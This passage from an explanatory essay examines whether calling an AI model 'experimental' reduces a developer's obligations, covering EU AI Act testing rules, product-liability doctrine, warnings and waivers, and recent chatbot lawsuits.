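Fortune (2026) reported an early accusation under the Act in February. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law, called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating. Since companies must follow the frameworks they write, a vague sentence in one could help a developer at least as much as an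 "experimental" label would.

### Testing on the public in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives companies a real advantage for testing a system on the public before they sell it, but they have to earn it. Under Article 3, a real-world test doesn't count as putting the system on the market as long as it meets every condition the Act sets. For tests outside an official sandbox, Article 60 contains most of these:

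- The company writes a testing plan, and the national regulator approves it. If the regulator says nothing for 30 days, that counts as approval unless national law rules it out.
- The company registers the test in an EU database.
- The test lasts no longer than it needs to and at most six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- Participants give informed consent beforehand. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data.
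- Qualified people oversee the test, and someone can reverse or disregard what the system decides.

People who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability must get suitable protection. Police tests don't require consent if asking for it would defeat the purpose of the test, but then the test must not harm the people involved. The company must report serious incidents and remains liable for any damage it causes.

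Reversibility is the most useful of these conditions for the argument about consent. A company testing software that ranks job applicants can have a person review the rejected applications before anyone is hired. Advice about medicines is much harder to reverse once a patient has taken the tablets, so in a careful test a pharmacist would check the advice before the patient received it.

Article 60 covers high-risk systems in listed fields such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Software that counts as a medical device has its own testing rules. An ordinary chatbot that answers a question about tablets usually falls under neither, so the man would get none of these protections unless the developer offered its model specifically for medical use.

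The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. The second exemption expressly excludes real-world testing. Supplying a product in the course of business counts as making it available whether or not anyone pays, so a company can't turn a free public preview into research just by calling it research.

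By late 2026 only some of this is in force. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Much of the resulting documentation goes to regulators and business customers, not the public. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, when Article 60 also began to apply. The main duties on high-risk systems were due to start then too, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for the fields that Article 60 covers.

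Until the postponed duties begin, a company may be able to sell hiring software without meeting them, while a company that openly runs a test has to get a plan approved and ask for consent. If so, a company would take on more obligations by honestly calling its release experimental than by presenting it as ready.

### Warnings, waivers and lawsuits

If the experimental model misses a dangerous combination and the man's mother ends up in hospital, the developer might argue that it had warned him, that he knowingly took the risk, or that he gave up his right to sue when he accepted the terms.

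American courts call knowingly accepting a danger "assumption of risk." Depending on the state, it can defeat a claim or reduce the damages. This defense usually requires that the injured person understood the particular danger, and a warning that the model "can make mistakes" is weak proof that the user knew nobody had tested it on medicines. The warning is an even weaker defense against a claim by the user's mother, who never accepted any risk. When a Tesla hit a young couple in Key Largo, the driver's acceptance of the company's warnings didn't defeat the resulting claims against Tesla.

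Warnings can help a developer more directly, by helping it win a lawsuit. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. But the journalist had doubted the answer, checked it and never published it. A warning is less likely to prevent harm this way when users can't check the answer themselves.

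A warning also has to cover what the company ought to know. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held manufacturers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products in proportion to the danger. If courts applied that standard to AI, a warning that says "we have not tested this" could become evidence against a developer that could have run the test in a week. Under American product law, a maker generally has to fix a danger when a reasonable safer design exists, even if it has warned people about the danger.

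Courts have not settled whether these rules apply to a chatbot. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, courts have hesitated to treat standalone software as a product, especially when it only gives information. There is little case law on patients injured by AI. The law firm points to *Sampson v. HeartWise*, an earlier case about software for preventing heart disease. The software's licence made the clinic responsible for reading scans and making diagnoses, and the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters. An AI developer might hope for the same result by telling users that the final decision is theirs. But the clinic employed people who could read a scan, while the man is asking because he can't judge the answer.

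Other rulings have gone against the companies. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that he could have found the correct rules elsewhere on its website. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible because he had no reason to doubt one part of the site more than another. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how much the app's warnings mattered.

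The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide have sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI cited terms under which people use the service at their own risk. It also said the teenager had broken its rules, including one requiring parental permission for users under 18. His parents argue that the product was defective. None of these cases depended on an "experimental" label, and a developer that relies on one would be making a fairly new argument.

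Terms that waive claims work best for optional activities. Many American courts enforce the releases people sign at gyms and ski resorts, though California courts won't enforce one that covers gross negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's Supreme Court rejected a release that a research hospital had made a patient sign on admission, because patients needed the hospital and couldn't bargain over its terms. A court might see a chatbot as closer to a gym, since people can choose another one or go without. That argument would be harder to make about an AI that renews prescriptions for people without a doctor.

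The Common Rule bars researchers from using a consent form to ask volunteers to give up any legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence. A company that calls its release an experiment and adds a broad waiver therefore does what researchers covered by the rule can't.

Developers' terms will soon protect them even less under European law. New EU rules on defective products expressly cover software and apply to anything that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Companies can't contract out of them. A court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to hand over evidence it has been ordered to disclose. In most cases a company can still escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself looked for. A developer that skipped a week of checks on prescription lists would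 have trouble using that defence.

### What a label can fairly do

A good label gives people information they can act on. The company could admit on the label that nobody has tested the man's model on lists of medicines, and add, "Do not use it to decide whether to take a tablet. We will publish our pharmacists' results by 31 March or switch off advice on medicines." Outsiders could then hold the company to that deadline.

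The label can fairly limit how much people rely on the product only if the developer's other choices agree with it. Anthropic backed up its warning by blocking some sensitive sites. Advertising the man's model as the best on the market for health questions could easily undercut the developer's warning, as Google's advertising for DermAssist could, and a court may then give the warning less weight.

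The label doesn't show him how large the risk is, and it doesn't mean his mother has accepted that risk. If the developer has the results, it should publish them next to the label. If it doesn't have them yet, it should limit who can use the model for medicines until the pharmacists have finished.
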